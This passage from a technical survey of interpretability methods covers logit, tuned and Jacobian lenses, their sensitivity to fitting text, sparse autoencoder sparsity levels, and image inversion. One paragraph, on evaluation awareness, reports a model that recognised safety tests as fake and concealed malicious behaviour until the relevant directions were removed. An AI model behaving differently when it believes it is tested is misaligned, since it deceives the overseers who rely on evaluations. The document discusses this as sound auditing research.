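Gu and colleagues argue that a consistent pair of matrices gives the logit lens a cleaner basis. Their experiments measure loss and alignment but don't test whether the lens reads middle layers better. The lens multiplies by $W_U$ and never uses the inverse, so a middle layer that stores information along a weak direction of $T$ would still be hard to read.

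## Fitted lenses: when the estimated map changes the reading

The logit lens multiplies a middle layer's state by the unembedding matrix as if that layer already used the last layer's coordinates. A fitted lens first applies another matrix, which maps the state into those coordinates. Researchers estimate this matrix from text they run through the model, so any error in the matrix affects every reading from the lens.

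The text used to fit a lens can greatly affect its readings. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted one lens on English text and another on Chinese text, and applied both to the same hidden states. In one of their two models, the lenses gave different top tokens for most prompts.

### Three ways to estimate the map

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, wanted to correct a bias in the logit lens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token probabilities differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. (By the same measure, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion differ by 0.0068 bits.) The tuned lens has a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$:

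$$z_\ell = W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Gradient descent adjusts both to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, measured by KL divergence. It starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, and runs for 250 steps with a weight decay of $10^{-3}$. Each step uses 262,144 tokens, for a total of about 66 million. Since gradient descent is slow along directions in which the states vary little, stopping after 250 steps probably leaves the lens close to the logit lens in those directions.

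A ridge translator tries to match the final hidden state instead of the final probabilities. It is the matrix $M$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \|M h_i - h_i^{\text{final}}\|^2 + \lambda\|M\|^2$$

which has the exact solution

$$M = \Big(\sum_i h_i^{\text{final}} h_i^T\Big)\Big(\sum_i h_i h_i^T + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

He and colleagues don't state $\lambda$ in the current version of their paper. In an earlier version, they report tuning it separately for each layer and always selecting the largest value they tried. Even this value was too small to affect the fit noticeably, so their translators are practically ordinary least squares. As with the seizure probes, the best penalty may lie outside the range they searched.

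The third method uses derivatives. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic published in July, introduced the Jacobian lens:

$$z_\ell = W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell), \qquad J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts},\; t \leq t'}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial h^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

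The derivative is a Jacobian, like those Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight subjects. Here it measures how the final state at position $t'$ changes with the state at position $t$, where $t'$ is the same as $t$ or later. The Jacobian lens averages these matrices over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

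| Lens | What it matches | Constant term | What steadies the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | Final token probabilities | Yes | Identity start, 250 steps, weight decay |
| Ridge translator | Final hidden state | No | Penalty $\lambda$ |
| Jacobian lens | Nothing, it averages derivatives | No | Averaging over positions and texts |

The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens can give different readings of the same state. For a question whose answer was "red" and whose intermediate step was "Mars", the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" over successive layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. It is trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps.

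Gurnee and colleagues also found that in roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity. Nearly all of its difference from the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. They conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input in those layers. If they initialized the matrix to the identity, as in the original recipe, the result may partly reflect that choice. Fitting the lens from a different initialization would help test this.

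### Averaging as a filter

The Jacobian lens has no penalty term, but averaging does similar work. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, a paper from August, worked out when the average derivative equals the least-squares slope. In one dimension, let $f$ be the function that the later layers compute and $p$ the probability density of the hidden state $h$. If $f$ doesn't grow too fast, integration by parts gives

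$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = -\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,(\log p)'(h)\big]$$

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $(\log p)'(h) = -(h-\mu)/\sigma^2$, so the right-hand side is $\mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)/\sigma^2$, the least-squares slope. Least squares must divide by a variance to get this slope (or by a covariance matrix in many dimensions), but averaging derivatives does not.

For other distributions, the two can differ considerably. For $f(h) = h^3$, both slopes are 3 if $h$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If $h$ is instead $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3 but the least-squares slope is 1. In many dimensions, a discrepancy that varies by direction can change which token ranks first.

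Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real hidden states are far from normally distributed, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In their own account, averaging over positions acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps steady effects and removes rapidly changing ones. Suppose a change to a state affects the final state at each of the next ten positions. If the effect has size 1 at all ten, the average is 1. If it starts at one half and halves at every position, the average is about 0.1. If it alternates between $1$ and $-1$, the average is 0. These averages work like filter factors, but they depend on how steady the effect is.

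Averaging over texts filters in a similar way. For a direction $v$ of length one, Ostrow and colleagues write the strength of the lens's response as a product:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect, $\rho_\tau(v)$ is the fraction that survives averaging over positions, and $\rho_c(v)$ is the fraction that survives averaging over contexts. A direction with a large effect in every text can therefore nearly disappear from the lens if the effect points a different way each time. Gurnee and colleagues average because they want to capture the model's general disposition to output a word rather than the word's role in one prompt. But averaging can erase content that matters to someone studying what the model is doing in that prompt.

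In four open models, the leading directions of the Jacobian lens had larger and more consistent effects than random directions. The theory implies that such a direction may explain almost none of the variance in the hidden states. Ridge favours directions in which the states vary a lot, so it and the Jacobian lens can keep quite different parts of the same state.

Ostrow and colleagues propose variants that weight each position by a rotating factor to pick out effects that change at a chosen rate. One variant would give the alternating effect a multiplier of 1 and the steady effect a multiplier of 0. The default lens is therefore the filter setting that picks out effects that do not change.

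### One hidden state, two fitting languages

He and colleagues changed only the text used to fit the lens, keeping the hidden states, model and procedure the same. They used C4, a collection of web pages, and tested Mistral's Ministral-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B.

| Model | Lenses compared | Prompts with different top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral | Jacobian, English and Chinese | 64 to 100%, depending on layer |
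| Ministral | Jacobian, same language, different texts | 1 to 10% |
| Qwen | Jacobian, English and German | Up to 87% |
| Qwen | Ridge, English and Chinese | Up to 94% |

Refitting within a language measures how much the readings vary with the sample. On Ministral, this variation is far too small to explain the disagreement between languages. The ridge result is harder to interpret because those translators were practically unpenalized, so some of the 94% may be noise. Refitting the ridge translator on other English texts would show how much.

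The earlier version of the paper gives an example using a Chinese prompt from Gurnee and colleagues that asks for the opposite of "small". At layer 26 of Qwen, the lens fitted on English ranked "large" first, with a probability of 26%, while the lens fitted on Chinese ranked 大的 ("large") first, with 73%. At the last layer, both lenses gave the model's actual answer, 大 ("big"), a probability of 98%.

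The reading depends on the state as well as the language the lens was fitted on, so one lens alone can't separate their effects. For a German version of the prompt, the lens fitted on Chinese gave English "large" at layer 24 and German "groß" at layer 29. The lens fitted on German gave "groß", "large" and "groß" at layers 24, 26 and 29.

### What the two lenses have in common

The words differ but often have similar meanings. To measure this, He and colleagues approximated each token's row of $W_U$ as a sum of a few learned features. They then divided each token's score among the features to see which contributed most. For a prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave its Chinese name, 伦敦. The same feature contributed most to both tokens' scores, making up 75% and 63% of the total from all features.

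In the earlier version, English and Chinese lenses on Qwen shared a dominant feature for 77 of 80 prompts, while readings from different prompts matched in none of 240 comparisons. But a prompt counted as a match if the dominant feature was the same at just two of four layers, and these could be layers where both lenses gave the same word. The current version counts each layer separately. The overlap is 81% at one layer for English and German on Qwen, and at most 78% for English and Chinese on Ministral.

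The overlap also depends on the dictionary, the learned set of features. He and colleagues note that a different dictionary, or a different limit on how many features are active, could divide the same score differently. In their dictionary for Qwen, "big" and 大 share a main feature, whereas "large" and "groß" have separate ones. A larger dictionary might split the shared feature by language, which would lower the measured overlap even though the network had not changed.

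The dictionary also depends partly on a corpus, because its training gives extra weight to tokens that the model predicts on English Wikipedia text. This probably matters much less than the text used to fit a lens, but it means the features are not a neutral reference either.

### Why more text of the same kind does not help

A simplified model shows how the disagreement can arise. Suppose a direction $v$ in a middle layer represents largeness. In English contexts, adding $v$ to the state moves the final state by a vector $e$ that favours "large". In Chinese contexts it moves the final state by an equally strong vector $c$ that favours 大. If a share $p$ of the fitting text is Chinese, the average is

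$$J_\ell v = (1-p)\,e + p\,c$$

The lens ranks "large" first when $p$ is below one half and 大 first when it is above. More text from the same source brings the estimate closer to this average but does not change the average or $p$. Sampling error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent texts, so tripling the corpus removes about 42% of it.

In this model, each lens correctly estimates an average over its own texts, and the definition of $J_\ell$ doesn't specify which texts to use. An equal mixture of languages would be another choice of $p$, no more correct than the others.

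If the later layers were linear, the derivative would be the same in every context, so every corpus would give the same Jacobian lens. The disagreement between languages is thus also evidence that the effect of a change in the network's state depends on the surrounding text.

When He and colleagues increased each corpus for Qwen from 100 to 300 prompts, the number of prompts for which the English and Chinese lenses gave words in different scripts fell from 39 to 33 of 80. For English and German, the number with different top tokens rose from 73 to 76 of 90. If the disagreement came only from noise, both numbers should have fallen. These changes are small, so the refits on Ministral are better evidence. The measured disagreement may also be too low, because the Chinese and German texts contain some English.

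### The robustness checks by the original authors

Gurnee and colleagues report in an appendix that their qualitative results hold for several variants of the Jacobian lens. They tried changing the layer at which the derivative stops, holding the attention patterns fixed while computing derivatives, using only the effect on the current position or only the effects on later ones, and taking the median over prompts instead of the mean. With as few as 10 prompts, the lens did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens, and increasing the number to 1,000 brought modest gains. Leaving out the first several tokens of each text, or positions followed by punctuation, made no meaningful difference.

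This doesn't contradict the findings on language, because they don't report fitting a lens on another language. The result for 10 prompts even agrees with the small differences between refits on Ministral. Their scores also measure something else, namely how often a known intermediate word appears near the top of the list and how much the output changes when they remove its direction. Two lenses can have the same average score and still disagree on many individual prompts.

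The tuned lens may be just as sensitive to the text it is fitted on. BLOOM is a multilingual model, but Belrose and colleagues fitted its lens on the Pile, a mostly English collection, because BLOOM's own validation data were not public. A lens fitted on French or Arabic text could give different readings of BLOOM's middle layers.

### Keeping only the strongest parts

Since the average contains many weak effects, Yan and colleagues tried leaving them out. For every pair of positions, they squared the size of the derivative matrix and called the result its energy. They then averaged only the matrices with the highest energy. They fitted the lenses for Qwen3-8B on 200 examples and counted the combinations of layer and position at which an expected concept was among the top ten tokens.

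| Position pairs in the average | Concept score |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Top 50% by energy | 18.6 |
| Top 20% | 22.1 |
| Top 10% | 22.0 |
| Top 1% | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 17.1 |
| All except same position | 15.0 |

As in the search for a truncation rank, an intermediate cutoff gave the best result. With the top 20%, the multilingual score rose from 40.1 to 48.4, but the score for questions with several reasoning steps fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4. The researchers compared the cutoffs on the same tasks they report, and the score does not penalize a lens for showing a concept where it doesn't belong.

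The bottom two rows of the table show that using only effects on the current position scores just 9% below the full lens. The lens is meant to find what a model is disposed to say now or later, but much of its success in this test seems to come from the current position.

A test on GPT-2 Small shows how a cutoff can improve a score without improving the lens. An independent experimenter fitted the Jacobian lens and compared it with the logit lens by how highly each ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers, which is not surprising because Gurnee and colleagues had found it the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. After the experimenter set all but the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ to zero, the Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers.

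However, only nine distinct tokens came first across 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas. The surviving entries belonged mostly to two coordinates known to be unusually large in GPT-2. Common tokens are often near the top of the model's real predictions, so a lens that returns them for every prompt can get a good average rank while revealing almost nothing about the state. Counting distinct top tokens is a simple way to check for this kind of error.

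In the same test, leaving the first 16 positions of each text out of the average improved the typical rank at early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. This setting had mattered far less in Sonnet 4.5. Early positions have a large influence on the average because they have the most later positions to affect. In a sequence of 128 tokens, the first 38 positions account for half of all position pairs. If the states there are unusual, as at the first position of Llama 2, they can distort the average. Even with these early positions left out, the logit lens remained ahead at every layer.

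### Language of thought and evaluation awareness

He and colleagues mainly criticize using lenses to find out which language a model thinks in. Gurnee and colleagues had found English words at the middle layers while the model processed the Chinese prompt about opposites, and took this as a sign that the intermediate computation was in English. A lens fitted on Chinese gives Chinese words for the same prompt in Qwen, so the words alone don't show which language the computation is in. Other researchers have also found English in the middle layers with the plain logit lens, and this criticism doesn't apply to their evidence because that lens isn't fitted on a corpus.

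Claims about evaluation awareness depend less on how the lens is fitted, because they concern a concept rather than a language. In some safety tests, the Jacobian lens gave words such as "fake" and "fictional", which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as the model recognizing that it was being tested. When they removed the corresponding directions from the hidden states, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. This is evidence that the directions affect the model's behaviour, whichever words the lens assigns to them.

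A negative result would be much weaker evidence. The direction for "fake" is the token's row of $W_U$ multiplied by $J_\ell$, so it changes with the fitting text. If the word doesn't appear, the model may not have recognized the test, or it may have represented the test in a way that has a different effect in the fitting texts. He et al. compared languages, not kinds of text, so we don't know how much a lens fitted on conversations would differ from one fitted on web pages. Since 10 prompts are enough for a usable Jacobian lens, an auditor could fit several on different kinds of text and check whether "fake" appears in all of them.

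## Sparse decompositions: how many features may be active

Researchers who split whole hidden states into features must decide how many may be active, as He and colleagues did when they split token scores. Many of them think that a network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, that each concept has its own direction, and that only a few concepts are active at any moment. To recover these concepts, they write a hidden state as a weighted sum of directions from a list that has many more directions than the state has dimensions.

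### More directions than dimensions

Take a two-dimensional state $(3, 4)$ and three candidate directions, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The weights $(3 - 0.6t,\; 4 - 0.8t,\; t)$ reproduce the state exactly for every value of $t$, so the problem fails Hadamard's condition of uniqueness. Three of the solutions are:

| Weights | Length | Sum of weights | Active directions |
|---|---|---|---|
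| 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 0 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The pseudoinverse returns the first solution, which has the smallest Euclidean norm and uses every direction. An L1 penalty, as in the lasso, selects the last solution, which has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, and so does a rule that allows only one active direction. Both the penalty and the rule assume that few features are active. If the network had added 3 along the first direction and 4 along the second, both would return a single feature that was not active.

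In 2003, David Donoho and Michael Elad published a theorem that gives a condition under which the sparsest solution is unique. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the list. If a solution has fewer than $(1 + 1/\mu)/2$ active directions, every other solution has more. For 32,768 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Google's Gemma-2-2b, $\mu$ is at least about 0.020, so the guarantee covers at most 25 active features. This limit is for the worst case, and most combinations probably remain recoverable well beyond it. The theorem also assumes that the directions are known, whereas researchers usually have to learn them from the same hidden states.

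### Sparse autoencoders and shrinkage

A sparse autoencoder learns the directions and the weights together. An encoder computes the weights $a$ from a hidden state $x$, and a decoder adds up the directions:

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one learned feature, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constant vectors, and $\sigma$ sets many of the weights to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ under some restriction on the weights. The sparsity level, or L0, is the average number of nonzero weights per token.

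The early autoencoders used an L1 penalty. Its effect is easiest to see with one feature whose true strength is $t$. The best weight $a \geq 0$ minimizes $(t - a)^2 + \lambda a$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a = t - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

or zero if $t$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a true strength of 3 becomes 2.5, and a true strength of 0.4 disappears. Ridge with the same $\lambda$ would halve both. An L1 penalty thus subtracts the same amount from every active feature, which makes all of them look weaker than they are and erases the weakest. (It needs a companion rule that fixes the length of the decoder's directions. Otherwise training could halve the weights, double the directions and pay half the penalty for the same reconstruction.)

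Newer designs avoid the shrinkage. TopK keeps the $k$ largest weights for each token at full size and drops the rest, much as truncation does with singular directions. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold, and researchers adjust L0 indirectly through a penalty. In every design, researchers must choose roughly how many features may be active.

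### What a wrong sparsity level does

Researchers have mostly treated L0, the average number of features active per input, as a matter of preference, since fewer active features give simpler explanations and more give better reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) that L0 has a correct value and that most public autoencoders use one that is too low.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with known features. In the smallest case, five perpendicular features were each present 40% of the time, so two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct answer, but training moved it away. Its directions for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first. When the first feature tended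 to occur without the others, the component was negative, and when the features were uncorrelated, there was none. They warn that in a language model, the direction for a French poetry feature might similarly gain a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

A larger case had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average:

| L0 | What the autoencoder learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every feature mixed with others, the frequent ones worst |
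| 11 | All 50 features correctly |
| 18 | Many features correctly, others mixed |

Mixing occurs because it improves the reconstruction. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions had 4.88. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ are present with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but the limit allows only $i$ to be encoded. Tilting the learned direction for $i$ towards $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ lowers the squared error by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$. When $j is absent or is also encoded, the tilt raises the error only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error, so gradient descent moves away from the correct directions.

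This proof explains less than the paper suggests. Because strengths are positive, the proof predicts a positive component for any two features that sometimes occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. It can't explain why some components are negative, or why none appear when features are uncorrelated, probably because it leaves out the constant vectors. In a trained autoencoder, $b_{\text{dec}}$ can supply the average strength of a missing feature. A tilt then helps only with departures from that average, which have the same sign as the correlation.

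Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with the lower curve. The experiment shows that below the true L0, this method would lead them to reject the correct dictionary, because its reconstruction error is higher there.

Starting training with too low an L0 is a more serious error than starting with one that is too high. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began at 20 and lowered L0 to 11, the autoencoder learned the right features, but when they began at 2 and raised it to 11, many features stayed wrong. Anyone unsure of the right L0 would do better to start high and lower it during training.

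### Looking for the right level in a language model

In a real network nobody knows the true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing. If many learned directions contain a piece of the same feature, they are more similar to each other than they should be. Their measure, $c_{\text{dec}}$, is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. In the artificial data it was lowest at the true L0, or near the true L0 when 50 features had to share 40 dimensions.

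They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, with many values of L0 and 500 million tokens for each. They also tested the autoencoders with sparse probing, in which a probe may use only a few of the learned features, on more than 100 classification tasks. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best just above that point. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

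The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that a very low L0 does damage, but weaker evidence that 200 is the correct number. In one layer of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was almost flat over a wide range and had its lowest point inside that range, well away from the steep rise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the measure is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one. They suspect that low L0 also explains some disappointing attempts to steer models with autoencoder features, but they did not test this, and sparse probing measures only prediction, not control.

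There may be no single correct number of active features (L0) either. On artificial data with 50 features, the best L0 dropped from 11 to 7.6 when the autoencoder had only 25 features, so the right L0 depends on the size of the dictionary. In Gemma, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some features and too low for others. JumpReLU suffered less from a high L0, perhaps because each feature has its own threshold. On the artificial data, it also settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalties, so the penalty needs less precise tuning.

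### Features that change with the random seed

The main evidence against simply raising L0 comes from a study of a different kind of instability, in which the features an autoencoder learns depend on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for the initial weights. They paired each feature in one run with a feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

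Autoencoders with 32,768 features trained on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features across runs, while those with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features made sense. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test rated its description at 0.87 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other run had little in common with it, and its vague description scored 0.56. A researcher who looks for a feature and does not find it might therefore have found it with a different seed. Using the same seed can also mislead researchers. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection,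 so features that match across layers there may be similar partly because the autoencoders started from the same point.

In GPT-2, autoencoders with an L1 sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK ones did, even at the same level of sparsity. This helps explain why earlier work was more optimistic. According to Paulo and Belrose, the earlier studies used L1 penalties and smaller dictionaries, which also increase agreement. For example, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds.

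Raising $k$ lowered the overlap between runs in Pythia, but the overlap should have risen if a higher L0 brought the learned features closer to one true set. The values of $k$ may already have been above the right level for that layer. Alternatively, runs with a low L0 could overlap because they learn the same incorrect mixtures of features. This mixing depends on which features occur together, which is the same for every seed. Measuring both the overlap and $c_{\text{dec}}$ on the same set of autoencoders would help to separate the two explanations.

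Later work makes the instability look less arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing hidden states and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. Although the unstable features differed between runs, together they lay in much the same low-dimensional subspaces. The data therefore seem to determine the subspace but not the axes within it.

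Such differences can occur even when reconstruction is good. According to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), functional behavior "does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

### Counting bits instead of features

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to choose the sparsity level and the size of the dictionary together, by the length of the resulting description. Imagine sending hidden states to someone who already has the decoder. For each token, the message must name the active features and give their weights, which takes at most about

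$$\text{L0} \times (B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where $D$ is the number of features in the dictionary and $B$ is the number of bits per weight. A low L0 shortens the message, but reaching the same accuracy with fewer active features requires a larger dictionary, and naming a feature then takes more bits. The best autoencoder is the one with the shortest message among those that reconstruct equally well.

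For a public GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per weight, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers of the hidden state takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, and only one entry active at a time, would take about 2,006 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this case, but they appear to have multiplied $B$ by $\log_2 D$ where their formula adds them. With the corrected figure, the autoencoder still has the shortest message, but by a much smaller margin, and it reproduces only 93% of the variance while the other two methods lose nothing.

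The difference between counting features and counting bits shows up when two features sometimes occur together. A dictionary can list $A$ and $B$ separately, or it can have three entries, for $A$ alone, $B$ alone and both. The three-entry version always has the lower L0, because one entry replaces two whenever both are present. Suppose each feature is present 10% of the time:

| Both present | L0, two entries | L0, three entries | Bits, two entries | Bits, three entries |
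|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly linked) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Minimizing L0 adds the combined entry in both cases, but minimizing bits adds it only when the features are strongly linked, which is closer to what a person would do.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Those with many active features learned small fragments, and those with very few learned whole digits that were almost copies of the training images. The shortest description, measured in bits, came from an autoencoder between these extremes, whose features looked like pen strokes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the same bit count to measure how concise an explanation is.

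Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the rule cannot choose an L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because changing L0 then changes the reconstruction error and the messages are no longer comparable. They are right, so only people who can train autoencoders of many sizes can use the rule. Someone also has to decide how much error is acceptable. That choice is still arbitrary, but it is easier to relate to the model's behaviour than a choice of the number of features.

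### The J-space and its sparsity level

A sparse decomposition can also use directions computed beforehand. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues use the Jacobian lens, which gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in every layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a hidden state again has many decompositions. They define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of at most $k$ lens directions, with no negative weights. They call the choice of $k$ "somewhat arbitrary" and usually keep it at 25 or less.

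Gradient pursuit estimates the part of a vector that lies in the J-space. It repeatedly adds the direction that best matches what remains unexplained, then adjusts all the weights. It is fast, but a poor early choice can keep it from reaching the best answer. It also tends to pick only one of several similar directions, so a word's direction may fit the state well even if the word is absent from the result.

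A wrong $k$ does less harm here than in training an autoencoder. The lens directions are fixed, so a low $k$ can change which ones appear and with what weights, but it cannot make them more similar to one another.

Gurnee and colleagues split vectors for known concepts into a J-space part and a remainder, then tested what each part does in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first test, the model thinks of an item in a category, such as a sport, and names it. They swapped one item's vector for another's and counted the swap as a success if the new item was among the model's top five outputs. The second test used questions such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has, which require an unstated intermediate step (spider). Here a swap succeeded if the answer for the new intermediate ranked first.

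| Test | $k$ | Variance in J-space part | Success, J-space part | Success, remainder | Success, lens directions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 16 | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 88% |
| Intermediate step | 25 | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 60% |

A small part of each vector therefore has most of the effect. The first test, however, used versions of the two parts rescaled to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling made it nearly four times as large relative to the remainder as it normally is. The 59% and 5% therefore measure each direction's effect at equal strength, not its contribution in normal operation.

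### Which conclusions depend on k

The share of variance depends most directly on $k$, since raising $k$ never lowers the best achievable share. The claim that about 93% of a concept lies outside the J-space therefore applies to a decomposition that uses 16 lens directions.

Some of the share is also due to chance. With a large vocabulary, even random directions include a few that happen to fit. For example, with 100,000 random directions and a hidden state of 8,000 numbers (an illustrative size, as Anthropic has not published Sonnet's dimensions), the best match would explain about 0.23% of an unrelated vector, and 16 such matches would explain nearly 4%. Gurnee and colleagues allow for this when they measure whole hidden states. Their ceiling of 10% of the variance is how much more lens directions explain than an equally large set of random ones, so the total share is higher.

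The same comparison gives $k$ a firmer basis than "somewhat arbitrary" suggests. They increased $k$ until the next lens direction improved the reconstruction less than the next random one did. The stopping point was typically about 25 across the middle layers and close to zero in the first third of the network. This sweep over $k$ measures only reconstruction. The main results include only one value of $k$ for each of the two swap tests, and the tests differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of $k$.

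The J-space part would probably still outperform the remainder with a different $k$, because gradient pursuit takes the best-matching lens directions first, but the exact figures might change. Lens directions alone succeeded in 88% of swaps in the first test, so the J-space part's 59% could rise with a smaller $k$ if the directions added later mostly dilute the concept. A smaller $k$ would also leave more lens directions in the remainder, which could raise the remainder's 5%.

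The result of the second test also depends on $k$. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the remainder while holding the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, and the swap's success rate fell from 28% to 6%. They conclude that the remainder works mainly by putting the concept back into the J-space in later layers. But the coordinates they held fixed were those of the tokens in the J-space part, so a larger $k$ would have blocked more routes back into the J-space.

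Evidence from outside the decomposition also supports the claim of limited capacity. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were among the lens's top 25 tokens at any point, counting all the middle layers together. The main pattern held when the researchers changed that cutoff. The paper also notes that the 25 directions from the stopping rule are not 25 separate concepts, since several lens directions can represent one concept together.

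The value of $k$ matters more when researchers delete the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues removed the 10 most active lens directions at each position and scored the model on 14 tasks. The model did almost as well as before on classification and simple factual questions, but much worse on translation, sonnet writing and multi-step reasoning. They take this as a sign that the J-space serves flexible reasoning and not automatic processing. They varied the strength of the deletion by changing the range of layers, but kept the number of directions at 10. In a related experiment on how models describe their experience, they report that larger values of $k$ tend to make the answers incoherent. Repeating the 14 tasks with different values of $k$ would show whether the tasks fall into two groups or whether the model also fails the simple ones once enough directions are removed.

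## Reconstructing an input from a hidden state

A sparse decomposition turns a hidden state into a list of features that someone still has to interpret. Researchers can skip that step by searching for an input that would have produced the state, since anyone can look at a picture or read a sentence. They started with image networks, where the effect of the regularization penalty is easy to see.

### Pictures from a code

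Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, took a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and tried to recover a photograph from the numbers at a single layer. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the code that the network computes from an image $x$, and $\Phi_0$ the code of the original photograph. Apart from a scaling constant, they searched for the image that minimizes

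$$\frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2} + \lambda_\alpha \sum_{i,j} |x_{ij}|^6 + \lambda_V \sum_{i,j} \Big[(x_{i,j+1} - x_{ij})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{ij})^2\Big]$$

The fraction measures how far the image's code is from the target. The norm penalty, with weight $\lambda_\alpha$, stays small until a pixel value becomes extreme. The total-variation penalty, with weight $\lambda_V$, increases with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. Gradient descent starts from random noise.

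The last layer has 1,000 numbers and a colour image of the required size has 154,587, so very different images can have nearly the same code. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept $\lambda_\alpha$ fixed and varied $\lambda_V$. The table gives the distance between the codes of the reconstruction and the original, as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of two test photographs:

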